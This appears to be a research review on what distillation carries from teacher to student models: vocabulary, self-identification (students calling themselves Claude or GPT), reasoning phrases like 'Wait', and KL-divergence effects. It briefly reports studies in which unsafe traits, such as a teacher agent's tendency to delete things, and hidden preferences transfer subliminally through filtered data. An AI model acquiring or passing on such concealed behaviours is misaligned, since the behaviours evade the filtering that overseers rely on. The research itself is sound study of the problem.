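Evaluators can easily forget to control for format. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) compares teachers fine-tuned to like, dislike or merely mention an animal. The teachers trained to dislike an animal picked up words such as "unpleasant", "annoy" and "avoid", regardless of which animal it was. This vocabulary appeared 1.7 to 2.3 times as often in the outputs of Qwen models and 1.3 to 1.5 times as often in those of Llama models. It came from the template of the teachers' training answers. If a student picked it up too, an evaluator without a control in the same format could easily mistake it for the teacher's own style.

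Teachers also differ in how often they answer correctly. To account for this, *Imprinting* (2026) starts with 16,364 science and mathematics questions and keeps only those that all four versions of a teacher, including a control with the same format, answered correctly at least once. Each student then trains on correct answers to the same set of questions. This filtering makes the training set lean towards easier questions.

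Removing names prevents a student from learning to write "I am Claude" by copying the sentence, but it leaves everything else that may go with the name. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every prompt and answer that mentioned a teacher's trait, such as a tendency to display negative emotion. The trait generally still transferred.

Several seeds are necessary because the results of fine-tuning can vary widely between runs. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), three training runs of one set-up produced students that showed a teacher's tendency to delete things in 8.8 to 59.8 percent of cases. The average was 35.5 percent, against a baseline of 1.2 percent. Using too few test prompts can also mislead. An initial evaluation on 20 tasks suggested that transfer between large and small models was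 stronger in one direction, but the difference disappeared in a larger evaluation.

### The name a student gives itself

The 2026 experiment in which OLMo-3-32B began calling itself Claude used most of these controls. Its 1,000 everyday prompts came from a public collection that also has human-written answers, with the role-playing chats excluded. Six models answered the prompts: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A filter dropped anything related to AI or to a model's identity. After training, each student answered 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, and another model classified the replies.

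After fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 5's answers, OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 54.0 percent of samples, compared with 52.8 percent after Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 2.8 percent after human answers. The human control matters even more for the GPT results, because training on human answers also made the model call itself GPT more often. It did so in 25.6 percent of samples before any training, 45.5 percent after human answers and 70.5 percent after GPT-4o's answers. About 20 points of the 45-point increase therefore occurred without any text by GPT-4o.

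Fine-tuning on Claude's answers about cheese or car repair can make a student model call itself Claude. The student had probably already learned to associate Claude's style with its name from web pages in its original training data, so fine-tuning on the style also brings up the name. OLMo-3's original training data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, which fits with the weak transfer from DeepSeek-V3. Across nine base models, the effect was stronger the later their training data ended. The students also tended to name older, better-known models from the teacher's family instead of the exact teacher. All of this evidence is indirect, since newer base models differ from older ones in many other ways.

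One test of whether style was responsible used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" language without formatting. A list of places became sentences like "Brazil have many cities." The test covered the three chat-tuned models with the largest effects, and the rewriting removed nearly all of the effect in two of them. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its original 66 percentage points, so it must have responded partly to something that survives the rewriting, such as the answers' content or its order.

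The caveman test shows that surface form matters. But caveman text is unlike any assistant's writing, not only Claude's, so it might suppress talk of being an assistant of any kind. Rewriting Claude's answers in the ordinary style of another chatbot would be a more precise test.

Fine-tuning on Claude's answers made Qwen3.5-397B more likely to call itself Claude, but did not give it Claude's political views. The model, already tuned for chat, called itself Claude in 40.3 percent of samples after one pass through Claude's answers and in 4.0 percent after training on human answers. The researchers then asked the Claude-trained model 20 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, five times each. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o hedged every time. We would expect this if the model had learned only Claude's writing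 style and name. However, the 1,000 training answers were to everyday questions and contained little that could have changed its views on Taiwan, so we can't infer what a larger and more varied training set would do.

This experiment used only one training seed per condition. A gap of 50 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and later researchers obtained broadly similar results with three of the same students. Smaller differences between teachers or students may well be noise.

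### Teachers that imitate one another

In the self-identification experiment, each model wrote training text in its own style. A follow-up separated writer from style by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another. The prompt either named the model to imitate or included three anonymous examples of that model's answers. Six pairings of writer and imitated model, two prompting methods and three student models gave 36 fine-tunes, all on the same 1,000 prompts in the same order.

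The researchers measured style with a classifier trained on the three teachers' ordinary answers. It identified the writer of new answers 82.1 percent of the time. The classifier divides 100 points among the three models for each text. They applied it to the teachers' imitations and to the students' answers to 100 neutral prompts outside the training set. They compared each result with the result for the same teacher's normal writing, which keeps the actual writer constant.

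| What changed under imitation | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Teachers' writing, towards the imitated model | +13.7 |
| Students' writing, towards the imitated model | +10.6 |
| Students' claims to be the imitated model | +0.3 |

About three quarters of the teachers' shift in style reached the students, and teachers that imitated better had students whose style shifted more. This is good evidence that phrasing transfers, because the same teacher wrote both training sets and only its style differed. The rate at which students claimed to be the imitated model hardly changed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to +2.2 points. The rate at which they claimed to be the teacher stayed 17.7 points above the level after training on human answers.

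So a student can take on a recognisable part of a model's style without taking on its name. It is unknown what causes the name to transfer. One possibility is a subtler trace of the writer that survives imitation and the classifier misses. The caveman rewriting would have removed such a trace along with everything else, so the results of the two experiments are compatible.

Incomplete imitation might also explain the result. In 35 of the 36 conditions, the classifier still scored the students' writing highest for the actual writer. If a student uses the name that best fits its style, a 10-point shift would often leave the name unchanged. The strongest condition, Gemini imitating GPT from examples, is some evidence against this explanation. It shifted the students' writing by 30.5 points on average over three seeds, but their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, with an interval that includes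 zero.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. When Gemini imitated Claude, its claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points with the named prompt and 15.9 points with examples. Its writing moved further with the examples, so even here measured style doesn't predict the name well.

Some evidence also suggests that an assumed identity can transfer under other conditions. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) instructed a Qwen model to take on another model's identity, then trained a Gemma student on its answers with all the names removed. After 100,000 examples from a Qwen model posing as GPT, the student ranked GPT first among the candidate identities. All five assumed identities ranked first when the researchers compared the students with ones trained on ordinary Qwen text. This experiment used a hundred times as much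 text as the imitation experiment, and ranking names is a more sensitive test than checking whether the student gives one unprompted. Either difference might explain why the results disagree.

Even without fine-tuning, familiar phrasing and claims about identity don't always occur together. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that text by this Llama model had much lower perplexity under the model than text by people or by models outside the Llama family. But the difference in perplexity had little to do with the probability the model assigned to having written the text. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 early replies, but it used openings like "I want to be direct with you" in only 11 percent of answers, compared with 88 percent for Claude Sonnet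 4.6. A test of phrasing therefore has to measure phrasing directly rather than rely on the name a model gives itself.

### Forward and reverse KL

All of these students trained on text the teacher had already written. When the teacher's probabilities are available, the experimenter can also choose where the text comes from and how training compares the two models at each token. The comparison usually uses one of the two directions of the KL divergence. If $q$ is the teacher's next-token distribution and $p$ is the student's, forward KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which SFT minimises, and reverse KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$.

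Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student rarely generates something the teacher often does. Reverse KL uses the student's probability instead, so it is large when the student often generates something the teacher wouldn't, but a teacher's phrase that the student never uses adds little to it.

The difference is clearest in the updates. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* derives how each divergence changes with the student's logit $z_v$ for token $v$:

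$$\frac{\partial\,\text{forward}}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - q(v), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{reverse}}{\partial z_v} = p(v)\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

Training moves the logit in the opposite direction. Suppose only two words are possible at some position, one Spanish and one English, and the teacher gives the Spanish word a probability of 0.4. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes up the student's logit for the Spanish word.

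| Student's probability for the Spanish word | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.0009 |

Under forward KL, the push toward a word gets slightly stronger as the word becomes rarer for the student, while under reverse KL it almost disappears. If a student never starts a sentence in Spanish, reverse KL barely trains it to do so, as long as the teacher also gives English a reasonable probability at that point.

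The loss of variety that Zucchet and Linderman observed under reverse KL can be large. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that 18.5 percent of the teacher's tokens had high entropy, compared with 6.8 percent of the student's after on-policy training with reverse KL.

### A teacher that reasons in Spanish

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* tested whether this difference affects the transfer of style. The teacher was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each science question, the teacher received a correct worked solution and an instruction to reason only in Spanish, except in the final answer. The student received only the question. The experiment varied which model wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. GPT-5 then judged whether the student's answers were mainly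 in Spanish, for 1,000 answers per condition. Some of these answered medical and arithmetic questions, which were outside the training subject.

| Who wrote the training text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (off-policy) | Spanish transferred almost completely | Spanish transferred almost completely |
| Student (on-policy) | Spanish transferred almost completely | Student mostly kept to English |

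Ordinary SFT on a teacher's answers belongs in the upper left cell, one of the settings in which the habit transferred.

The proposed explanation for the exception is that a student that writes its own training text begins in English. When the teacher predicts how an English sentence continues, it still gives English words a good deal of probability despite its instruction. Reverse KL mainly penalizes words to which the teacher gives little probability, so the student can continue in English. (One sentence in the appendix credits forward KL with this robustness, but the results and the rest of the argument concern reverse KL.) The explanation is less complete for the off-policy case, where reverse KL did transfer Spanish. There, the paper suggests only that training on the teacher's text biases the student towards the teacher's style.

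The experiment used one training run per condition and one judge. Spanish is also an extreme case of style. By the figures above, reverse KL should protect a student mainly from habits it almost never shows. If the student already writes "Certainly" a tenth of the time and the teacher writes it more often, reverse KL pushes the student toward the word about half as hard as forward KL does, which is enough to transfer the habit. Counting Spanish answers could also miss a partial transfer, because the trained student's perplexity on Spanish answers might have fallen a lot even if it still wrote in English.

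*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) supports this narrower reading. It studied on-policy training in which the teacher is the student itself with a correct solution in its prompt. The solution makes the teacher's writing shorter and more assertive. On mathematics problems, the average gap between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities was 0.263 for style tokens such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks, and 0.083 for numbers, operators and mathematical symbols. Four earlier methods of this kind all shortened the student's mathematical answers during training. These methods used several different objectives, so their results don't contradict the Spanish result, but they show that a student's style can change even when it writes its own training text.

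Pan and colleagues' remedy uses the same logic as control text. They prompt the teacher once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one in an identical template, then subtract the second set of log probabilities from the first. This largely cancels the stylistic changes that come from having any solution in the prompt, so more of the remaining signal falls on tokens that matter for the answer.

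Traits other than phrasing can also transfer in on-policy training. Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher's preferences, which can transfer through lists of numbers, also transferred when the students generated the training data and the teacher supplied only probabilities. In their experiments, this method transferred preferences more consistently, and with less training, than SFT on the teacher's own numbers.

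### Classifiers compared with perplexity

Classifiers and perplexity can both detect borrowed phrasing, but they respond to different features of the text. Sun and colleagues' main experiment shows which features a classifier can use. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model to identify which model wrote each one, and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. They then altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

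| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 |
| Same, with the words in random order | 88.9 |
| Same, with the letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Only the formatting, with the text masked | 73.1 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 |

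Word choice alone is usually enough to identify the writer. A simple statistical model that counts single words and pairs of words reached 85.5 percent accuracy, using words and phrases such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Word order adds some information, and student models can learn patterns in word order too. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduce their teachers' sequences of parts of speech.

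The results for paraphrased and translated text show that a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure style alone. A paraphrase changes much of the wording, so a classifier that is still right 91 percent of the time must be using something else, such as how much detail an answer gives or which points it includes. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) measures this effect for a classifier that identifies who wrote a scientific abstract. The classifier was right 53.2 percent of the time on the real abstracts and 31.0 percent of the time on versions with the same content in a neutral style. Guessing would have been right 0.5 percent of the time. An evaluator who uses a classifier should measure its accuracy on neutral versions like these and use that as the baseline.

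Perplexity is no better than a classifier at separating wording from content, but it is computed token by token, so the evaluator can see which words caused a change. It can also detect a change that seldom appears in the student's output. If training raises the probability of a teacher's phrase from 0.001 to 0.05, the phrase's surprisal drops by 3.9 nats, a clear change in the scores. The student would still use the phrase only one time in 20, so a classifier might need many answers to detect the change.

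Classifiers are more useful than perplexity when the evaluator doesn't know how a model's text was sampled. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five temperatures a single Llama model had used for each answer. It was right 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so temperature only slightly affects the features a classifier uses. Perplexity can change a great deal with temperature for the same model. A classifier also needs only text, so it can compare a student with a closed teacher whose probabilities are unavailable.

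A classifier can only choose among the writers it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8 percent of them to ChatGPT. So if a classifier attributes a student's writing to the teacher, that writing is closer to the teacher's than to the other candidates', but it may still not be very close. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a separate language model for each human author and attributes a text to the author whose model predicts it best. A new author can then be added without retraining the other models, though a single classifier takes less compute if the list of authors is fixed.

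*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) also allows the answer "none of these". It computes a text's log perplexity under a candidate model and compares it with the model's average entropy along the same text. If the model wrote the text, the two should nearly match, so a large gap rules the model out. A match doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, though. For example, a model might open with "Certainly" half the time and with "Sure" and "Of course" a quarter of the time each. A writer that uses "Certainly" and "Sure" equally and never writes "Of course" has the same average surprisal under this model, 1.04 nats. The test would not distinguish the two, but a classifier trained on enough answers from both would quickly learn to use "Of course" to tell them apart.

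When the probabilities of two possible teachers are available, the evaluator can combine the two approaches. *The Balloon Effect* scores each training answer under two teachers and averages the difference in log probability per token. The same calculation works on a student's answers. With teachers $q_A$ and $q_B$ and a student $p$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{q_A(v)}{q_B(v)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_B) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_A).$$

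The score is the cross-entropy of the student's text under teacher B minus its cross-entropy under teacher A. The subtraction cancels the student's own entropy, so a student doesn't gain just by writing predictable text. It also cancels the difficulty of a subject that is equally hard for both teachers to predict. If teacher A opens with "Certainly" 80 percent of the time and teacher B does so 30 percent of the time, and both otherwise open with "Sure", a student that opens with "Certainly" 70 percent of the time scores 0.31 nats in favour of A.

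A student that always says "Certainly" scores 0.98, although it is further from A than the first student is, because it is also much further from B and the score measures only the difference between the two distances. A classifier can have the same problem, since a text that exaggerates a teacher's most distinctive habits is easier to attribute to that teacher. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found this kind of exaggeration in GLM 5.2, which wrote "I appreciate" in 61 percent of its answers when told that it was Claude, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 1 percent. Scoring the teacher's real answers under the student as well guards against rewarding exaggeration, because it penalises the student for what it leaves out.

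## Testing whether reasoning style transfers

A student model can write "Wait" as often as its teacher without ever finding a mistake afterwards. A test of reasoning style therefore has to do more than count the teacher's phrases. It also has to check whether the student uses the teacher's reasoning strategies at the right moments and whether they help it solve problems, which is harder to measure.

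### Word counts

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 920 answers from DeepSeek-R1. They then counted words in solutions to the 2024 AIME problems written by DeepSeek-R1, the fine-tuned student, and the base model. DeepSeek-R1 and the student had similar word counts, with many hesitant or conversational words ("wait", "maybe", "hmm") and many connectives ("but", "alternatively"). The base model used few of either.

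Hu and colleagues could check whether getting better at mathematics was enough to make a model write this way, because other researchers had trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and no teacher's text. The strongest of these models, DAPO-32B, scored 50.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, far above the base model, yet it almost never wrote "wait" or "maybe". It used mathematical words such as "define" and "simplify" about as often as DeepSeek-R1's student did. The student's hesitant words must therefore have come mainly from DeepSeek-R1's text.

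Training can also remove such words. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions, using 40,000 reasoning traces by Kimi K3. Before training, every trace by Qwen3-8B contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Only 11 percent of Kimi K3's traces did, and after training, 13 percent of Qwen3-8B's did. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1.2 to 31.0 percent over the same training.

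Kimi K3 may not usually reason in this style. The researchers had shown it the correct product and told it to be concise, and either could explain why it seldom backtracked. The student learned the style of its training text, which can differ from the teacher's style elsewhere. When Aneesh and colleagues told the trained student to consider alternatives, it used backtracking phrases 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve.

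### Tracing sentences to a source

Word counts depend on a list of words that someone chose in advance. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoid this by comparing how probable each sentence is under three models, a method they call provenance tracing.

1. The trained student answers a set of test problems.
2. A program splits each answer into sentences, wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before a capital letter. Special markers, such as the one that opens the reasoning, count as separate sentences.
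3. The teacher, the untuned student and the trained student each score the whole answer, which gives three probabilities for every token.
4. For each model, the program takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each sentence.
5. It assigns the sentence to one of four classes by comparing the three means.

After the first step, no model has to generate new text, so the method takes fairly little compute. It requires the teacher's probabilities, so most closed models can't be used as the teacher.

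The geometric mean of a sentence's token probabilities is the reciprocal of the sentence's perplexity under the same model, so a high value means the sentence is predictable under that model.

Write $T$, $S$ and $D$ for the means under the teacher, the untuned student and the trained (distilled) student. The program applies these rules in order:

- **Shared:** no two of the three means differ by more than $\alpha$.
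- **Teacher:** $T - S$ is greater than $\beta$.
- **Student:** $S - T$ is greater than $\beta$.
- **Boosted:** everything else. The teacher and the untuned student roughly agree, but the trained student differs from at least one of them.

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 after ten people had looked at charts of sentence probabilities and marked the differences that seemed negligible. For each model and test, they chose the $\beta$ that best separated the classes, and the values fell between 0.1 and 0.2. The invented sentences below come from a solution to the notebook problem, with $\beta$ set to 0.15.

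| Sentence | $T$ | $S$ | $D$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three notebooks cost £7.20. | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | Shared |
| Wait, does the discount apply to all three? | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.58 | Teacher |
| Let me check this by dividing by three. | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.67 | Boosted |

In the first row, the largest difference is 0.06, so the sentence is shared. In the second, the teacher's mean exceeds the untuned student's by 0.31. If those two values were swapped, it would be a student sentence. In the third, the teacher and the untuned student differ by only 0.06, but the trained student is well above both.

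A single word can decide a sentence's class. Suppose nine of a sentence's ten tokens have a probability of 0.8 under both the teacher and the untuned student, and the tenth, "Wait", has a probability of 0.3 under the teacher and 0.01 under the untuned student. The geometric means are 0.73 and 0.52, so provenance tracing assigns the sentence to the teacher. The method can therefore detect borrowed phrasing as well as borrowed reasoning, and the evaluator has to read the sentences to tell which.

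### What the tracing found

Liu and colleagues traced three models. Two were students of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The third, LIMO-v2, was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on only 800 examples from several teachers. Each model answered every 2024 AIME problem 16 times and every question in GPQA-D, a set of difficult science questions, eight times.

Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, partly because the untuned students could not properly produce the marker that opens the reasoning. Many early sentences also analyse the question and plan the next steps, which may be typical of the teacher. Across positions, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the text on average.

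Liu and colleagues also sorted the sentences by function. Nearly all shared sentences carried out a step of the solution, while boosted sentences more often checked earlier work or changed the approach. Sentences typical of the untuned students sometimes did these things too, so training made more frequent what the students already did to some degree. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this account. Several students were trained on 17,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On a set of olympiad problems, a single answer from a trained student was about as likely to be correct as at least one of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before training, so the untuned students could already produce many of the solutions if given several attempts.

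To check whether the teacher class depends on the real teacher, Liu and colleagues took a student of DeepSeek-R1 and substituted gpt-oss-120b for DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher in the analysis. Teacher sentences became the rarest class, and student sentences relatively common. The method therefore responds to the particular teacher, not only to strong reasoning in general.

Whether a class of sentence is linked to correct answers depends on the class and on the size of the student. In the 7B and 8B students, correct answers contained a higher share of teacher sentences than wrong ones did. In LIMO-v2, this held only early in the answer. Boosted sentences were more common in LIMO-v2's correct answers, at least in the later parts, but in the two smaller models they were more common in wrong answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that training can strengthen the student's unhelpful habits along with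 its helpful ones.

These are correlations across all the problems in a test. If answers to easy problems contain more of one kind of sentence, that kind will be more common in correct answers even if it doesn't help make them correct. With 8 or 16 answers to every problem, it would be better to compare correct and wrong answers to the same problem.

### Limits of the method

All the sentences come from the trained student, which biases the comparison in its favour. Any other model's average surprisal on that text is higher by a KL divergence, so $D$ will tend to be the highest of the three values and many sentences will look boosted, even if fine-tuning changed the student in ways unrelated to the teacher. The fourth rule also doesn't check the direction of the change. If the teacher and the untuned student both give a sentence 0.5 and the trained student gives it 0.3, the sentence counts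 as boosted although training made it less likely.

The comparison between $T$ and $S$ doesn't involve $D$, but sampling still affects it. The count leaves out sentences that the untuned student would have written but the trained student no longer writes. It would help to trace a control student trained on human answers and to score text that the trained student did not write. Liu and colleagues did some of this scoring. On the teacher's own answers to test problems, the trained student's probabilities were only slightly further from the teacher's than on the training answers. This is good evidence of transfer because the student did not generate the text.

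The untuned student's limits can also look like the teacher's influence. The 7B student began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens. Soon after that point, nearly all of the trained student's sentences were teacher sentences. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the student relies on the teacher's patterns there, but a model past its context length gives low probabilities to almost any text, so $T - S$ would be large whatever the style. The other two models, which can read longer texts, did not show the effect.

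The thresholds apply to differences in probability, so they are too lenient on improbable sentences. If $T$, $S$ and $D$ are 0.11, 0.02 and 0.10, the sentence is classified as shared, although its perplexity is 9 under the teacher and 50 under the untuned student. Comparing log probabilities would avoid this. The means are also per token, so if the teacher has a different tokenizer, the usual correction is to divide by bytes instead.

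### Choosing training text with more teacher sentences

Liu and colleagues reasoned that if teacher sentences are associated with correct answers, a student should learn more from text with many teacher sentences. They had to choose the text before training the student, so they used only $T$ and $S$. For each question, they had several answers by the same teacher and kept the one with the most teacher sentences. They compared this with a random choice and with GRAPE, an earlier method that keeps the answer closest to what the untuned student would write. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests.

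| Teacher and student | Random | GRAPE | Most teacher sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

The gains over a random choice are consistent, at 1.7 to 2.5 points, but much of the benefit may come from length, since longer answers have room for more teacher sentences. In the first pairing, always choosing the longest answer gave 57.9 percent, 1.7 points better than a random choice. That leaves 0.8 of the 2.5-point gain for the teacher sentences themselves. In a separate experiment with science questions, the method raised accuracy on GPQA-D from 39.9 to 42.9 percent, or about six more correct answers out of 198.

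Other researchers recommend the opposite. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) selects the correct answer whose early steps the student could most easily have produced, to limit the errors that build up when the student continues its own text.

### Whether students learn when to think longer

Provenance tracing works one sentence at a time, so it can miss habits that span a whole answer, such as how much work to put into a problem. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such habits transfer, using 14 models. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about a person who tries and fails to copy how people walk in another city, and forgets how to walk normally.

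The study tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, and six instruction-tuned models as the students' baselines. The models solved arithmetic problems, syllogisms and other reasoning tasks for which earlier researchers had recorded how long people took. For each model, the study correlated the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens with the logarithm of the human solving time. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two logarithms rise exactly in line with each other, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

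| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| Six students | 0.34 | 90.0 |
| Six baseline models | 0.53 | 85.7 |

The students' reasoning was about as long as DeepSeek-R1's overall, but they distributed it differently. Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students learn to imitate the length of the teacher's reasoning but don't learn when length is useful. They argue that this is because SFT weights all tokens equally, which gives the student no signal about which parts of a long solution were necessary, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher only when the whole attempt succeeded.

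The study also proposes a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which students' answers are about 2.44 times as long as the baseline models' answers, regardless of difficulty. This can't explain the drop in correlation, because multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The 2.44 figure comes from average tokens divided by accuracy, so it doesn't show that each answer grew by this factor.

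Another problem is that the study compares the 7B student with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but according to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek trained that student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Part of the difference between 0.53 and 0.34, and part of the difference in accuracy, may therefore come from instruction tuning that the student never had.

With that caution in mind, it is hard to say that the students lost their original reasoning ability, because on average they were more accurate than the baseline models on all six tasks. The largest gain was on syllogisms, from 83.9 to 96.4 percent. Human solving time is also an imperfect standard for a language model, since a problem that takes people a while may be easy for a model. A student that spends too many tokens on easy problems wastes computation, but spending more tokens on hard ones can still help it.

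Other students do write more on harder tests. Hu and colleagues' student, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, wrote 7 times as many tokens as its base model on MATH500 and 12 times as many on the harder 2024 AIME. One of Li, Cao and colleagues' students, trained on solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 6 times as many tokens as before training on MATH500 and 19 times as many on the AIME. These figures compare whole tests, but when Hu, Peng and colleagues compared only problems of the same kind, the correlation with human times was 0.21 for the students and 0.38 for the baseline models. Students may learn that competition problems need long solutions without learning which problems of the same kind, such as syllogisms, need longer ones.

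### Decoration or part of the ability

The exact wording of a reasoning style mostly doesn't affect the ability to reason, but the order of the steps and how each depends on the previous one are part of that ability. The evidence comes from experiments that change either the wording or the structure of the steps in the training text and keep the other largely the same.

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) prompted GPT-4o, which had no special training in long reasoning, to write in DeepSeek-R1's style. The prompt told it to restate each problem, explore approaches, check its results and then combine them, marking each shift with phrases such as "Wait" or "What if". They kept 18,242 correct solutions from each model and trained three student models on each set. They also made two altered sets, one with GPT-4o's final answers replaced by wrong ones and one with the reasoning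 removed from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent.

| Training text | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o in the borrowed style, wrong final answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o in the borrowed style | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

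Training on GPT-4o's imitations of DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave the two smaller students most of the benefit of training on the originals, and gave the largest about half. However, besides changing GPT-4o's phrasing, the prompt made it check its work and consider alternatives, which raised its own score on MATH500 from 75.4 to 81.2 percent.

The reasoning in the wrong-answer experiment was still correct up to the final answer, so the result doesn't show that style works without substance, as Lippmann and Yang acknowledge. The wrong answers also lowered the Qwen student's score on the 2024 AIME from 46.7 percent to 26.7 percent. The experiment lacks a control using correct step-by-step solutions by GPT-4o in its ordinary style. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the borrowed style and how much from seeing any worked solution.

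Li, Cao and colleagues separated wording from structure more directly. They took 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them in several ways and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For the wrong-answer condition, they used the same number of solutions with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Change to the training solutions | Accuracy (percent) |
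|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| No change | 66.3 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers only | 63.1 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| 67 percent of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| 67 percent of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67 percent of steps replaced with steps from other problems | 52.0 |

Removing the typical words lowered the score by about 3 points. Even that drop may be mostly noise, since removing a fifth of them lowered the score by 4 points and removing half barely changed it. Disturbing the order of the steps removed nearly all of the gain. Students trained on disrupted solutions still sounded like reasoning models. After training on solutions with 67 percent of the steps deleted, the student used the typical words 45 times as often as before training, yet it solved fewer problems.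 Over 92 percent of the answers by students trained on shuffled steps began with a phrase such as "Alternatively", even though they had not yet proposed anything.

The experiment shows that a student can learn a way of working from text with many local errors, as long as the steps still follow from one another. The paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content does not, is an overstatement, because a student trained on solutions with every digit replaced could solve almost nothing.

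Banning "wait" after training lowered the AIME score of Hu and colleagues' student by 11 points, while removing the word from the training text did much less harm. The student trained without "wait" still learned to reconsider its work, but the other student had learned to do so using the word and then could no longer use it. After the ban, that student tried other approaches or questioned its own work about 9 times per answer, down from 15 or 16. So a student can come to rely on a particular phrase, even if another phrase would have served equally well during training.

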